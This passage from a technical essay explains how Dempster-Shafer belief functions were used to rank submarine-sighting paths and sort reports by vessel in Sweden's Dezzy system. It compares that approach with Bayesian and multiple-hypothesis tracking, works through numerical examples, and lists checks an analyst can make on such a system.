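In the worked example, "neither" had a support of exactly 0 because no cell of the table lists "neither" alone. Its support would still be 0 with different numbers or any number of reports.

This is because weights can only support a report, and doubts count against journeys. A path with only one true report contains no journey, so doubts can't rule out the possibility that exactly one report is true. The evidence therefore never rules out every possibility.

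The effect is largest when the reports are weak and the journey is nearly impossible. With weights of 0.3 for both reports and a doubt of 0.8, the conflict is 0.072 and the results are:

| Path | Support | Plausibility | Pignistic probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both reports true | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Only report 1 true | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Only report 2 true | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Neither true | 0 | 0.53 | 0.17 |

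When two poor sightings hardly fit together, it is quite possible that nothing was there. The plausibility of "neither" is more than twice that of "both true". But if the program sorts by support, "neither" comes last, below a journey that the vessel almost certainly could not have made. More evidence of the same kinds would not help, because "neither" would still have a support of 0.

Pearl read support as a measure of proof, and on that reading the 0 is correct, because a witness who may be mistaken does not prove that the sea was empty. *The Transferable Belief Model and Other Interpretations of Dempster-Shafer's Model* (2013) draws a comparison with Ekelöf's theory of legal evidence, in which the court cares more about whether the evidence worked as proof than about how probable the charge is. That suits a trial, where the defendant doesn't have to prove innocence. It is a problem in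 a ranked list, where a hypothesis that nobody could have proved looks like one that the evidence refuted.

Bayesian search models avoid the problem by giving "nothing there" a probability from the start. In *Non-Myopic Sensor Control for Target Search and Track* (2023), a target exists with probability *r*, so "no target" starts at 1 − *r* and the possible positions share *r*. The same can be done with paths by multiplying each path's starting probability by its plausibility and rescaling. The stronger pair of reports had weights of 0.8 and 0.6. If "neither" starts at 0.9 and the other three paths share 0.1 equally, "neither" ends at 0.66 and "both true" at 0.15, which moves "neither" from the bottom of Dezzy's list to the top. "Neither" ranks first whenever its starting probability is above about 0.68, provided the weights measure only the strength of the reports, not how rare submarines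 are.

Leaving out the base rate therefore pushes "neither" down this list whenever submarines are rare.

A different theory can bias the ranking in the opposite direction. *Uncertainty modelling and computational aspects of data association* (Houssineau, Zeng and Jasra, 2020) presents a tracker based on possibility theory, which gives each hypothesis a credibility between 0 and 1. This credibility is an upper limit on the hypothesis's probability, much like plausibility. If every observation could be a false alarm with a credibility of 1, the explanation that they are all false alarms would also have a credibility of 1, and no other explanation could rank above it. The designer therefore has to set the credibility of false alarms below 1, and how far below is again a judgement.

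Dezzy did allow for the missing hypothesis that there was no submarine. A separate function estimated the number of submarines and gave an interval for each possible number, including zero. Another calculated the support for at least one submarine being inside a rectangle that the user drew on the map. The builders suggested using this second function to decide when an incident had begun, meaning when false reports could no longer explain the flow of reports. An analyst who opened only the path list would have seen neither result.

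### Which number sorts the list

According to the overview, the system shows the user either the *n* most likely paths or all of them in order of likelihood, each with its interval. The overview does not specify which number the ranking uses. The choice does not change the order for the strong pair of reports, but for the weak pair it determines whether "neither" ranks above or below "both true".

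No measure gives the best decision in every case, according to *A new generalization of the proportional conflict redistribution rule* (2008), which describes support as pessimistic, plausibility as often too optimistic and pignistic probability as a common compromise. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018), a review of the available criteria, also covers methods that leave some options unranked. One strict method puts a path above another only if its support exceeds the other's plausibility. For the strong pair, this method puts "both true" (support 0.32) above "only report 2 true" (plausibility 0.26) but ties it with "only report 1 true" (plausibility 0.53). A list with such ties would be less convenient, but it would show how little separates the top two paths.

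Schubert (1995), in *On ρ in a Decision-Theoretic Apparatus of Dempster-Shafer Theory*, worked on this question for the Swedish system, starting from a method by Thomas Strat. The parameter ρ (rho) is the probability that whatever the evidence leaves open turns out as favourably as possible. If acting on the right path is worth 1 and acting on any other is worth 0, the value of choosing a path is

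support + ρ × (plausibility − support)

The list is ordered by support when ρ is 0 and by plausibility when ρ is 1. If one path has both higher support and higher plausibility than another, ρ doesn't affect their order, which is why the strong pair gave the same ranking throughout. ρ matters when one interval lies inside another. In the weak pair, "both true" has [0.02, 0.22] and "neither" has [0, 0.53], so "neither" ranks higher once ρ exceeds 0.06. Sorting by support therefore amounts to assuming that the open questions almost never resolve in favour of "neither".

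Strat suggested asking at what value of ρ the decision would change. Schubert added that a value near 0 or 1 suggests the decision maker may be ready to decide, while one near 0.5 is a reason to collect more information. Schubert proposed treating all values of ρ as equally likely when a decision can't wait. For someone who only wants the best expected result, this is the same as setting ρ to 0.5 and comparing the midpoints of the intervals.

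Schubert intended this proposal for ordinary businesslike decisions where little is known and no adversary controls the outcome. But the method was meant for anti-submarine intelligence, where the captain of the intruding vessel chooses the route and presumably tries to pass where nobody is looking, so it is doubtful that the no-adversary condition holds, at least for the choice between routes. Using the midpoint also favours wide intervals. In Schubert's example with four choices, the one with the interval [0.2, 1.0] has the lowest guaranteed value, yet it is the best choice over half the range of ρ, more than any of the others. In a list of paths, this would favour the path the analyst knows least about.

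### Computing cost and near-ties

The older method combined all the evidence step by step. With *n* reports there are *n* weights and *n*(*n* − 1)/2 doubts, and the number of steps grows roughly as 2 to the power *n*². Bergsten and Schubert estimated that a supercomputer of the time could handle six reports this way. Their formulas raised the limit to 36 reports, with 666 pieces of evidence, on a machine running for ten minutes at a billion operations a second.

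Calculating the support of just one path takes those ten minutes. Thirty-six reports have about 69 billion paths, and calculating the support of each at that speed would take more than a million years. Faster machines help little, because the work for one path grows as *n* × 2ⁿ. China's LineShine, which sustains 2.198 billion billion operations a second, was the fastest supercomputer in the November 2026 ranking reported in Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*. If the calculation could use all of that speed, it would run two billion times faster, but the limit would rise only from 36 reports to about 66.

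Plausibility takes far less computation. The formula needs at most a few dozen multiplications for a path through 36 reports, and a program that only ranks the paths can skip the division by 1 − conflict, which is the same for every path. A standard shortest-route algorithm can find the most plausible path in about *n*² steps without listing every path. This makes it tempting to sort long lists by plausibility, which is biased towards connecting everything.

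Computing time was rarely a problem for the submarine reports. Bergsten and Schubert wrote that analysts often had fewer than ten interesting observations in a given period, because few came in and they soon became too old to be of use. With ten reports, computing all 1,024 paths takes about ten million steps, but deciding what to do with the 1,024 results is harder.

Bergsten and Schubert warned that larger sets of reports may produce many paths with similarly low support and plausibility, and that if none stands out, the calculation is useless for decision support. For example, if ten reports each have a weight of 0.5 and every journey has a doubt of 0.1, the most plausible path is the one in which all ten reports are true, with an interval of about [0.001, 0.49]. If all paths start out equally likely, this path has a probability of 1.2%, and each of the ten paths that leave out a single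 report has a probability of 0.7%. Together, those ten paths are more than five times as likely as the top-ranked path.

By the same calculation, the probability that the vessel was at the position in report 6, on any path, is 64%. Bergsten and Schubert suggested moving in this direction, to paths that specify some reports and leave the others open. According to the earlier overview of Dezzy, some way to merge many alternatives into a single event is necessary in practice. An analyst who wants to know whether the vessel passed a certain strait can then add up the probabilities of all the paths that go through it, instead of choosing between hundreds of variants that differ elsewhere.

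Trackers developed since then still face this exponential growth and handle it by discarding hypotheses. *GPU-GLMB* (2025) assigns each measurement either to an existing track or to clutter, meaning a false alarm, so ten measurements and three tracks give 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations. The program samples from these, discards those below a threshold and keeps a fixed number of the most likely. *Asynchronous Distributed Multi-Sensor Fusion Over Sensor Track Hypotheses* (Draves, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tracks aircraft with simulated satellites. Each satellite first connects its own measurements, which reduces the problem, but the number of hypotheses can still grow exponentially, so the program also prunes them. It keeps about eight hypotheses for a group of observations best explained by one target, and about 83 when the best explanation involves four. To build the displayed picture,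 it takes the highest-scoring hypothesis, sets aside the observations that hypothesis uses, and repeats the process with the rest.

Pruning makes real-time tracking possible, and satellites supply far more data than fishermen do. But pruning can discard an explanation with a poor early score before an observation arrives that would have favoured it. Draves and colleagues also add a bonus to a hypothesis for each satellite track it includes, because they prefer one well-explained target with many sources to two targets that split those sources. The bonus favours connection, as Dezzy's plausibility formula does, and is easy to find and change because it is a number in the score.

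### The line on the map

When an analyst plotted a path, Dezzy joined the path's reports by the shortest routes through the water. Bergsten and colleagues stated that these were not the submarine's true routes, and that Dezzy gave no information about how the submarine travelled between reports.

The difference can be large. Suppose two sightings are 20 kilometres and four hours apart in open water, and the submarine can make 5 knots. It could have covered 37 kilometres in that time, so halfway through the journey it could have been up to 15.6 kilometres to either side of the line on the screen. A ship searching along the line would probably miss any trace of it. If the sightings are only two hours and ten minutes apart, the submarine must have travelled almost straight and stayed within a kilometre of the line.

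The ranking favours journeys with time to spare because they have the lowest doubt. For these journeys, however, the drawn line is the least reliable guide to where the vessel went. The top-ranked path may therefore have the least trustworthy line, although every line on the map looks equally definite.

A path also stops at its last report. If that report is three hours old, a submarine making 5 knots may now be 28 kilometres away in any direction the water allows. To estimate the submarine's present position, the analyst has to go back to the evidence map, which does not take the path's direction into account.

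## Sorting reports by object and counting the objects

Dezzy's path ranking assumed that all true reports came from one vessel. If there may be two submarines, someone must first sort the reports by vessel, and the reports don't include that information. Suppose one submarine is in the north of an archipelago and another is in the south, and good witnesses report both within an hour. If a single path calculation treats both reports as sightings of one vessel, the journey between them is nearly impossible, so the conflict is high and at least one accurate witness looks unreliable. The mistake is harder to notice if the reports are six hours apart, because one vessel could easily make the journey. The reports then don't conflict, and the top-ranked path combines sightings of both submarines into a voyage that neither made.

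### Two bakers' shops

Schubert (1993), in *On Nonspecific Evidence*, developed a sorting method for the submarine system and illustrated it with a burglary example. Somebody has broken into a baker's shop at One Baker Street. An experienced investigator estimates a 0.4 probability that the shop at Two Baker Street was also burgled. There are four witnesses, two of whom don't know that there may have been two burglaries.

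| Witness | Description of the burglar | Shop | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brown-haired, not an employee | One | 0.8 |
| 2 | Brown-haired employee | Not stated | 0.7 |
| 3 | Red-haired | Two | 0.6 |
| 4 | Brown-haired | Not stated | 0.5 |

If all four describe the same burglary, Dempster's rule gives a conflict of 0.81. Schubert treats such conflict as evidence that the reports don't belong together, an idea he credits to Lowrance and Garvey. For submarines, the conflict comes from the same doubts about journeys that Dezzy used to rank paths.

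### The metaconflict

A sorting divides the reports into groups, one for each supposed object. Two kinds of evidence count against it:

- ***c*ᵢ**, the conflict inside group *i* when its reports are combined.
- ***c*₀**, the conflict with prior belief about the number of objects, which is the total prior mass on every number other than the one this sorting uses.

Schubert treats each of these as a mass on "this sorting is wrong" and merges them by Dempster's rule. The result is the metaconflict:

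Metaconflict = 1 − (1 − *c*₀) × (1 − *c*₁) × (1 − *c*₂) × … × (1 − *c*ᵣ)

The best sorting has the lowest metaconflict. The term 1 − *c*₀ is the prior mass on the number of groups used, so the formula multiplies how likely that number seemed beforehand by how well the reports fit together.

With one burglary, the metaconflict is 1 − 0.6 × 0.19 = 0.88. The best sorting into two burglaries puts witnesses 1 and 4 at One Baker Street and witnesses 2 and 3 at Two Baker Street. The conflicts within these groups are 0 and 0.42, so the metaconflict is 1 − 0.4 × 0.58 = 0.77. Two burglaries give the lower metaconflict, although the second group combines a brown-haired employee and a red-haired man into one burglar. A third burglary would remove this contradiction, but the investigator assigned no mass to three burglaries.

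### A small change in the prior

Suppose a group of submarine reports has a conflict of 0.6, and splitting the group in two leaves conflicts of 0.1 and 0. The table shows the metaconflict for two slightly different prior beliefs.

| Prior mass on one and two objects | One group | Two groups | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.30 | 1 − 0.70 × 0.4 = 0.72 | 1 − 0.30 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.73 | One object |
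| 0.65 and 0.35 | 1 − 0.65 × 0.4 = 0.74 | 1 − 0.35 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.69 | Two objects |

The answer changes from two submarines to one when the prior mass on one object passes 0.692. A screen that shows only the more plausible answer would therefore show one submarine at 0.70 and two at 0.65, although no naval analyst could have justified choosing 0.70 over 0.65 from what was known about foreign submarines. If the program rescaled the two plausibilities to add up to 1, it would give two objects 49% at 0.70 and 55% at 0.65, and the user would see that the question is open.

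The prior matters this much because nothing else limits the number of groups. Removing a report from a group can never raise the conflict there, and a report on its own has nothing to conflict with. Without *c*₀, assigning each report to a separate submarine would therefore always get the best possible score, 0.

The analyst's prior belief that there are no objects does not affect the choice of how many groups to use. If the analyst puts 0.90 on "no submarine", 0.07 on one and 0.03 on two, the scores in the example are 0.972 for one group and 0.973 for two, so one group still wins with the lower score. The high scores are the only sign that there may be no submarine, so the user also had to consult Dezzy's separate estimate of the number of submarines.

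### Moving one report at a time

Ten reports can be sorted in 115,975 ways, and twenty in about 52 trillion. Schubert's program therefore searched step by step:

1. It started with the number of groups that had the highest prior mass.
2. It calculated how the conflicts would change if it moved each report to each other group.
3. It made the single most favourable move and repeated the calculation until no move lowered the metaconflict.
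4. It went on to larger numbers of groups, skipping any number whose *c*₀ alone was higher than the best metaconflict so far.

For the bakeries, the search starts with all four witnesses in one group. It skips three and four groups, moves witness 1 into a second group (0.80), then moves witness 4 into that group too (0.77) and stops. Checking all seven ways to split four reports into two groups confirms that this split is the best.

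Schubert warned that the search guarantees only a local optimum, a sorting that no single move can improve. For example, suppose reports A and B do not conflict, and neither do C and D. The conflict is 0.3 between A and C and between B and D, and 0.6 between A and D and between B and C. If the search starts with A and C in one group and B and D in the other, moving any one report puts it with a report it conflicts with at 0.6, so the search stops. Exchanging B and C would remove all conflict, but that takes two moves. Running the search from several starting points reduces this risk. With ten reports or fewer, which was common for the submarine material, a present-day computer can try every sorting.

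### What "two submarines" means on a screen

Conflict and prior belief can only count against a sorting, so its support is always 0. In the second row of the example, the evidence interval is [0, 0.32] for two groups and [0, 0.26] for one. If the program displays "two submarines", that sorting is only the least contradicted of those it tried, but a commander will probably think there is evidence for two.

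Analysts can misread "one submarine" in the same way. The program keeps two reports together if they do not conflict and the prior favours one object, even if nothing else connects them. It may also keep weak reports together when no single vessel could have made the journey. If each report has a weight of 0.3, the conflict is only 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, because most of the mass allows for at least one of them being false. With prior masses of 0.65 for one group and 0.35 for two, one group has a plausibility of 0.59 and two groups have 0.35, so the program would assign both reports to one submarine.

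Conflict between two reports thus has two explanations, separate vessels or a false report, and the metaconflict does not distinguish them.

### Reports that could belong to either group

The best sorting places every report in exactly one group, even when another group would suit it almost as well. Schubert (1996), in *Specifying Nonspecific Evidence*, called it overconfident to treat these placements as certain, and instead calculated how plausible it is that each report belongs to each group. If adding a report raises a group's conflict from *c* to *c*\*, the evidence against the report belonging there is (*c*\* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

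Adding witness 1's report to the Two Baker Street group would raise the group's conflict from 0.42 to 0.79, so the plausibility that the report belongs there is only 0.37. The plausibility is 0.85 for the report from witness 4, who mentioned only brown hair and could easily have seen either burglar.

The method also estimates how far a report may be false. For witness 2, the evidence is 0.42 against keeping his report with witness 3's, 0.56 against moving it to the other group, and 1 against assigning it to a separate burglary, because the prior rules out a third burglary. A report that belongs to no burglary must be false, so the degree of falsity of witness 2's report is the product of the three figures, 0.24. This result also depends on the prior. If the investigator had assigned probabilities of 0.6 to one burglary, 0.3 to two and 0.1 to three, the method would still choose two groups,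 but the degree of falsity would be 0.16.

Schubert then discounts each report twice, for possible falsity and for uncertain membership, and uses it in every group where it might belong. The mass of witness 2's report in the Two Baker Street group falls from 0.7 to 0.23. Support for that burglar being an employee falls from 0.48 to 0.19, mainly because witness 1's report, which describes an outsider, might belong to that group. The size of the drop depends on the membership formula, which Schubert chose because it met five reasonable conditions, though other formulas could meet them too. Similarly, a submarine sighting that might concern either of two vessels would count for less in each vessel's path calculation.

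Schubert warned against sorting the reports again after discounting them. Discounting reduces the conflicts that keep the groups apart, so a second sorting would be more likely to mix reports about different burglaries.

### A distribution over the number of objects

*Finding a Posterior Domain Probability Distribution by Specifying Nonspecific Evidence* (Schubert, 1995) replaces the single chosen count with a probability for each possible count. The discounted reports in a group support the existence of that group. In the bakery case, this support is 0.48 for the burglary at Two Baker Street and 0.73 for the one at One. The support for both is 0.48 × 0.73 = 0.35, so the evidence rules out a single burglary to degree 0.35. The prior of 0.6 for one burglary therefore falls to 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.39, while the prior of 0.4 for two does not change. After rescaling, the probabilities are 0.494 for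 one and 0.506 for two.

"Two burglaries" and "49% one, 51% two" come from the same four witnesses, but the second is much harder to misunderstand. It still has weaknesses. The reports can only support "at least" some number of objects, so they can raise the count but never lower it. The prior is also used twice, first to help choose the groups and then in combination with the evidence from those groups, even though Dempster's rule assumes independent evidence.

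### Evidence that reports belong together

A conflict of 0 between two reports is no reason to think that they concern the same thing. Schubert's *Clustering belief functions based on attracting and conflicting metalevel evidence* therefore adds evidence from outside the reports to suggest which ones belong together. In his example, intercepted communications may show that two sighted objects are in contact and so probably belong to the same military unit.

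Outside evidence that connects reports can give a sorting some support. Suppose four reports form two pairs, and the evidence connects the reports in one pair to degree 0.5 and those in the other to degree 0.6. If there is no conflict, the support for the sorting is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The meaning of a connection depends on what analysts are counting. For example, radio contact between two submarines would place them in the same operation, but would also show that they were separate vessels.

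### From vehicles to units

The Swedish group later applied the method on land. In *Conflict-based Force Aggregation*, Cantwell, Schubert and Walter sorted intelligence reports by vehicle and then vehicles into units, level by level. At each level, the program compares a group with templates that describe what known types of unit contain.

Schubert's *Evidential Force Aggregation* works through an example with two reports about different vehicles. The first report assigns a mass of 0.5 to two tanks and 0.3 to two vehicles that are either tanks or armoured personnel carriers. The second assigns 0.6 to one or two vehicles of either kind. The rest of the mass in each report is uncommitted. The two templates are a unit of four tanks and a unit of three carriers. The tank unit fits better, with a fit of 0.625 against 0.5, and gets a mass of 0.75.

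Nobody reported four tanks. Of the 0.75, 0.5 comes from the report of two tanks, which rules out the unit of carriers. The other 0.25 is half of the mass that fits both templates equally well. The calculation assumes that the list of templates is complete. If a third template of two tanks and two carriers is added, the same formulas give the tank unit only 0.47. An opponent's unit with a mix of vehicles that no template covers would still appear on the map as one of the listed units.

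*Reliable Force Aggregation Using a Refined Evidence Specification from Dempster-Shafer Clustering* describes a related method, which chooses a template based on the reports that firmly fit a group and then uses it to re-sort the doubtful ones. This can recover useful reports, but if the template is wrong, reports that happen to agree with it will be added to the group and make it look more convincing than it should.

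### Multiple-hypothesis tracking

Most trackers used a different method. In the 1970s, Donald Reid, an engineer at Lockheed, had the idea of keeping several hypotheses about which object a measurement belongs to and deciding between them later. Reid published the method, multiple-hypothesis tracking, in 1979. In an interview, *Birth Multiple Hypothesis Tracking* (Chong and Reid, 2024), Reid admitted to writing only enough code to produce the 1979 paper's figures. *Forty Years of Multiple Hypothesis Tracking* (2019), a review by Chong, Mori and Reid, reports much interest at the time in naval ocean surveillance, where contacts were sparse and their positions alone were not enough to determine which belonged together. The Swedish analysts had much the same difficulty.

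Each new measurement may come from an object already on record, from a new object, or from nothing at all. The tracker creates a hypothesis for each case and calculates its probability. Suppose there is one vessel on record, with a detection probability of 0.5, and its predicted position has a probability density of 0.04 per square kilometre where the new contact appears. The tracker expects 0.01 new vessels and 0.03 false alarms per square kilometre. (These values are made up.)

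| Origin of the contact | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The known vessel | 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.020 | 50% |
| A new vessel, the known one undetected | 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 | 12.5% |
| False alarm, the known vessel undetected | 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.015 | 37.5% |

The tracker keeps all three, and a later contact may reverse their order. Schubert's original method chooses one sorting before it ranks any paths, and it has no group for false reports. But Reid's method also depends on prior assumptions. For example, doubling the expected rate of new vessels raises the probability of a second vessel from 12.5% to 22%.

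When a program keeps several hypotheses, tracks on the screen may jump or exchange identities each time a new contact changes which hypothesis is best. Chong, Mori and Reid note that researchers have given this display problem less attention than the algorithms. An operator who sees a submarine vanish from the map needs to know whether it left or the program reinterpreted an old report.

The Journal of Advances in Information Fusion's *Special Issue on Multiple-Hypothesis Tracking* (2019) calls the method the leading one in operational use, at the core of many surveillance systems. Its guest editors work on the method themselves, but others also count it among the main approaches. Vo, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *An Overview of Multi-Object Estimation via Labeled Random Finite Set*, list three, and sorting by evidence theory is not among them:

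- **Multiple-hypothesis tracking** keeps competing explanations apart.
- **Joint probabilistic data association** updates each track with a weighted average of all the measurements that might belong to it. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, explains that the track's uncertainty stays large if those measurements disagree. This resembles Schubert's partial membership.
- **Random finite sets** treat the number of objects as unknown from the start and estimate it together with their positions. Versions that label each object can handle more than a million trajectories, according to Vo and colleagues.

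These methods count well when data are plentiful. In a test with 20 simulated vehicles, *GPU-GLMB*, a labelled tracker, counted them almost exactly after the first moments. But it received an average of five detections per vehicle every tenth of a second, with no false alarms, whereas a submarine analyst might get five doubtful reports in a night. *Causal neural set filtering for online multi-target tracking* (2026) reports that the main limitation of its learned tracker is that it compresses prolonged uncertainty about which measurement belongs to which object into a single estimate. With reports as sparse as the Swedish ones, that uncertainty could last for the whole incident.

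## What an analyst needs to be able to check

Few analysts could repeat Dezzy's calculations by hand for a whole night of reports. But the steps from report to ranking go wrong in a limited number of ways, and each of these suggests something specific to look at or try. (Whether such checks improve people's judgement is a separate question.)

| What to check | What goes wrong otherwise | What the analyst should be able to do |
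|---|---|---|
| Provenance and shared origin | Retellings of one sighting count as separate witnesses | Trace each report to its first observer and merge those with the same origin |
| Weights | A grade becomes a mass that nobody intended | See each weight and who set it, then change it |
| Completeness of the frame | A listed possibility gains support because the true one is missing | See the list and add to it |
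| Conflict removed | A contradiction disappears in the rescaling | Read the conflict and find the reports that cause it |
| Quantity displayed | Support, plausibility and probability look alike as a colour or a rank | Identify the number and see both ends of the interval |
| Runner-up hypotheses | A near-tie looks like a finding | See the next hypotheses and how probable the visible ones are together |
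| Inputs that decide the result | One weak assumption settles the order | Find which inputs reverse the order, and at what value |
| Age of the data | The result depends on old sightings or an outdated sensor record | See the time of each report and the last test of each sensor |

It makes sense to start at the top, because mistakes in the upper rows also distort the lower ones.

### Origins and contradictions

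Provenance is the record of where a report came from and what people or programs did to it on the way. Dezzy provided some of this information. According to Bergsten and colleagues, a user could point at any report on the map and read everything the database held about it, or plot only the reports from the last few hours, from one area, or above a chosen weight. An analyst would also need to know who had talked to whom to recognise that five reports repeated the same rumour.

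The same problem arises when several programs analyse the same material. Suppose one program detects propeller noise in a hydrophone recording and another detects engine noise in the same recording. If each conclusion gets a mass of 0.6 for "submarine", Dempster's rule combines them to 0.84, although both are wrong if the hydrophone picked up a ferry. *Provenance-Based Interpretation of Multi-Agent Information Analysis* (2020) describes a system for a simplified version of this situation, in which autonomous programs reach conclusions by several routes. The system tracks the chain from source to conclusion, so that users can judge a conclusion by the confidence, assumptions and diversity of the sources behind it.

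Once each report's origin is recorded, double counting is easy to correct. The program can use the cautious rule for reports with the same origin and Dempster's rule for reports with different origins, so that five reports of two sightings count as two pieces of evidence.

Shared origins also affect how to read the conflict. *Singular sources mining using evidential conflict analysis* looks for sources that differ from the majority by measuring how much each one contributes to the conflict. A simple way to try this is to leave out one source at a time. Suppose three reports support "submarine" and one opposes it, each with a mass of 0.6. The conflict is 0.56. Removing the opposing report lowers it to 0, while removing one of the others lowers it only to 0.50, so the opposing report appears to be the outlier. But if the three supporting reports all retell one sighting, there is only one independent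 source on each side. The conflict should then be 0.36, and neither source stands out.

### Possibilities that nobody listed

*Sherlock Holmes Doesn't Play Dice* (2023) argues that probability theory cannot express the suspicion that something unforeseen may turn up, because, like Dempster's rule, it assumes a complete list of possibilities. In the earlier example of three failed searches, the high conflict was at least a warning that the submarine might be somewhere else, but often there is no such warning.

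The Swedish navy took some underwater sounds for submarines, but researchers later attributed them to animals. Suppose the frame for such a sound holds only "submarine" and "surface vessel", leaving out animals. Nobody can find a ship that was near the hydrophone, so the analyst assigns a mass of 0.6 to "not surface vessel". In this frame, that is the same as assigning 0.6 to "submarine". After three such recordings, the support for "submarine" is 0.94, with no conflict.

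If "animal" is on the list, the same evidence puts 0.94 on "submarine or animal", so the support for "submarine" is 0 and its plausibility is 1. More recordings of the same kind would never show that the shorter list is incomplete, because they would all fit it perfectly. An analyst could find the gap by asking whether each item points to a submarine or only rules out the other listed possibilities. Adding "something else" to the list makes the analyst ask this, since an absence of ships is no evidence against "something else".

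*Belief and Surprise* (Hsia, 2013) uses belief functions to analyse a case from the Gulf War. In February 1991, Allied bombs hit a bunker where many civilians were sheltering, killing many people. Two pieces of evidence had suggested that the bunker was military. Satellite photographs showed military personnel going in and out, and the bunker had military communications with installations elsewhere.

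Hsia asked how much the second piece of evidence should have added to the first. He measures confidence in a belief by how surprised its holder would be to find it false, and uses letters instead of numbers for the amounts. If, for example, each piece alone justified a confidence of 0.7, Dempster's rule would give 0.91 for the two together. The rule requires the pieces to be independent, which here means that if the bunker is a civilian shelter, news of military communications must not change how surprising it would be to see soldiers there. Hsia thinks the news would probably make the soldiers less surprising, because anyone who knew about the communications would already suspect something odd was going on. He concludes that the two pieces together should not give much more confidence than either alone.

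Hsia uses the bunker case to discuss independence, but it also illustrates an incomplete frame. He assumes for simplicity that the bunker is either military or civilian, but it could be both, with soldiers in one part and families in another. Photographs of soldiers and intercepted messages are evidence of military use, so in a frame with all three possibilities their mass goes to "military only or both".

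| | Frame: military, civilian | Frame: military only, civilian only, both |
|---|---|---|
| Support for military use, pieces treated as independent | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Plausibility that civilians use the bunker | 0.09 | 1 |
| Support for military use, following Hsia's caution | about 0.7 | about 0.7 |
| Plausibility that civilians use the bunker | about 0.3 | 1 |

Correcting the independence mistake raises the plausibility of civilian use from 0.09 to about 0.3. Correcting the frame (the list of possibilities) raises it to 1, because neither piece of evidence counts against civilians being there. Someone deciding whether to bomb a bunker needs to know both whether soldiers use it and whether civilians do. A frame that treats "military" and "civilian" as opposites can't separate these questions, so it is worth comparing the frame with the decision that depends on it.

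### Would the first path stay first?

The two-report path example, with weights *p*₁ = 0.8 and *p*₂ = 0.6 and a doubt *q*₁₂ = 0.5, is small enough to test completely. "Both reports true" came first and "only report 1 true" second. Leaving out the division by 1 − conflict, which is the same for both, their supports are:

- both true: *p*₁ × *p*₂ × (1 − *q*₁₂)
- only report 1 true: *p*₁ × (1 − *p*₂) × *q*₁₂

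The weight *p*₁ cancels in the comparison, and "both true" leads as long as *p*₂ is greater than *q*₁₂. Sorting by plausibility gives the same condition. With pignistic probabilities, the order changes at a doubt of 0.61 instead of 0.60.

| Doubt about the journey | Conflict | Both true | Only report 1 true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.24 | [0.32, 0.66] | [0.21, 0.53] |
| 0.60 | 0.29 | [0.27, 0.56] | [0.27, 0.56] |
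| 0.65 | 0.31 | [0.24, 0.51] | [0.30, 0.58] |

Changing only the assumed type of submarine can raise a path's doubt from 0.50 to 0.65, which is enough to change which path ranks first. Suppose a silent sensor on the route gives a doubt of 0.5. If the analyst has assumed a fast type, the speed required for the route adds no doubt. With a slower type, it might add a doubt of 0.3, and the two combine to 1 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65.

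The ranking also depends on the sensor's condition. If the sensor has gone untested for months and there is an even chance that it is broken, the doubt it contributes falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Even with the slower submarine, the combined doubt is then only 0.475, and "both true" returns to first place. For the slower submarine, "both true" ranks first if the chance that the sensor was working is below about 86%. Analysts should therefore be able to look up when a sensor was last tested.

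The ranking also depends on the weight of report 2. If *q*₁₂ stays at 0.5, "both true" no longer ranks first once *p*₂ drops below 0.5. If analysts disagreed about that weight as widely as Samet's captains did about a "fairly reliable" source, some would rank "both true" first and others would not.

At a doubt of 0.5, the intervals that Dezzy displayed beside the top two paths would overlap a good deal, a sign to the analyst that their order may not be firm. The conflict of 24% is a weaker sign, since it would be only 31% after the order reversed. Dezzy also drew links between a chosen report and others that could concern the same vessel, leaving out links whose value was below a threshold. The value of this link is 1 − *q*₁₂, so it falls from 0.5 to 0.35 when the doubt rises to 0.65. With a threshold of 0.3, the same line would appear on the map in both cases. An attentive analyst could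 therefore tell that the top two paths were close, but would have to rerun the ranking with other assumptions to learn that their order reverses at a doubt of 0.6.

Longer lists also need a figure for how much the screen leaves out. *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning* (Henrion and Druzdzel, 2013) describes a study in which people thought aloud about small puzzles. In one, a man starts sneezing in a new acquaintance's house and may have either a cold or a cat allergy. He notices small paw prints, which make a cat more likely and a cold less likely. Then he hears a small dog, which could explain the prints, so a cold becomes more likely again.

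People often handled such puzzles by comparing one or more complete stories. Henrion and Druzdzel point out that this can work well with the few most probable stories, but leads to severe bias if a likely one is missing. Each path in a list is one such story. In the earlier example with ten reports, the first five paths cover only 4% of the total probability, while in the two-report example the first two cover 82%. If this percentage were printed under the list, readers could see that they should rely much less on the first list than on the second.

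### What Dezzy's users could try

Bergsten and colleagues intended users to experiment. Users could select reports, change the sensors, treat some reports as false, or assume a different type of submarine, and then see how the system's answer changed. They could also vary a report's data, such as its time or position, through the Cantor database. If they knew the command languages of the underlying programs, they could add functions by editing a menu file.

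It matters which of these changes the analyst makes. Suppose report 2 in the example now seems worthless:

- If the analyst deletes the report or marks it false, the path through report 1 alone has the interval [0.8, 1].
- If the analyst sets its weight to 0, the same path has [0.4, 1], because the vessel may still have been at the second position even though the report is no evidence of it.

The first change is right when the witness turns out to have seen a buoy and no vessel was also present, and the second is right when the witness turns out to have been drunk. A button labelled "remove" could make either change, so the user has to check which one it makes.

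An analyst can quickly find out which value a program displays by entering one made-up report with a weight of 0.6 in an empty part of the sea. A result of 0.6 means the program displays support, 0.8 means pignistic probability, and 1 means plausibility. If the program uses Pearl's conversion with a base rate of 5%, the result will be 0.12. Entering the same report again shows how the program treats duplicates, since support rises to 0.84 if it counts the two reports as independent.

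The demonstration system also included a simulator, UBSSIM, that generated reports from fictional incidents in which the true track was known. Bergsten and colleagues suggested simulating many incidents to estimate how often a given set of sensors would detect, locate and follow an intruder. Analysts could use the same runs to count how often the true path ranked first or among the first five. That would test the method under the simulator's assumptions, though real witnesses may make mistakes that the simulator doesn't imitate.

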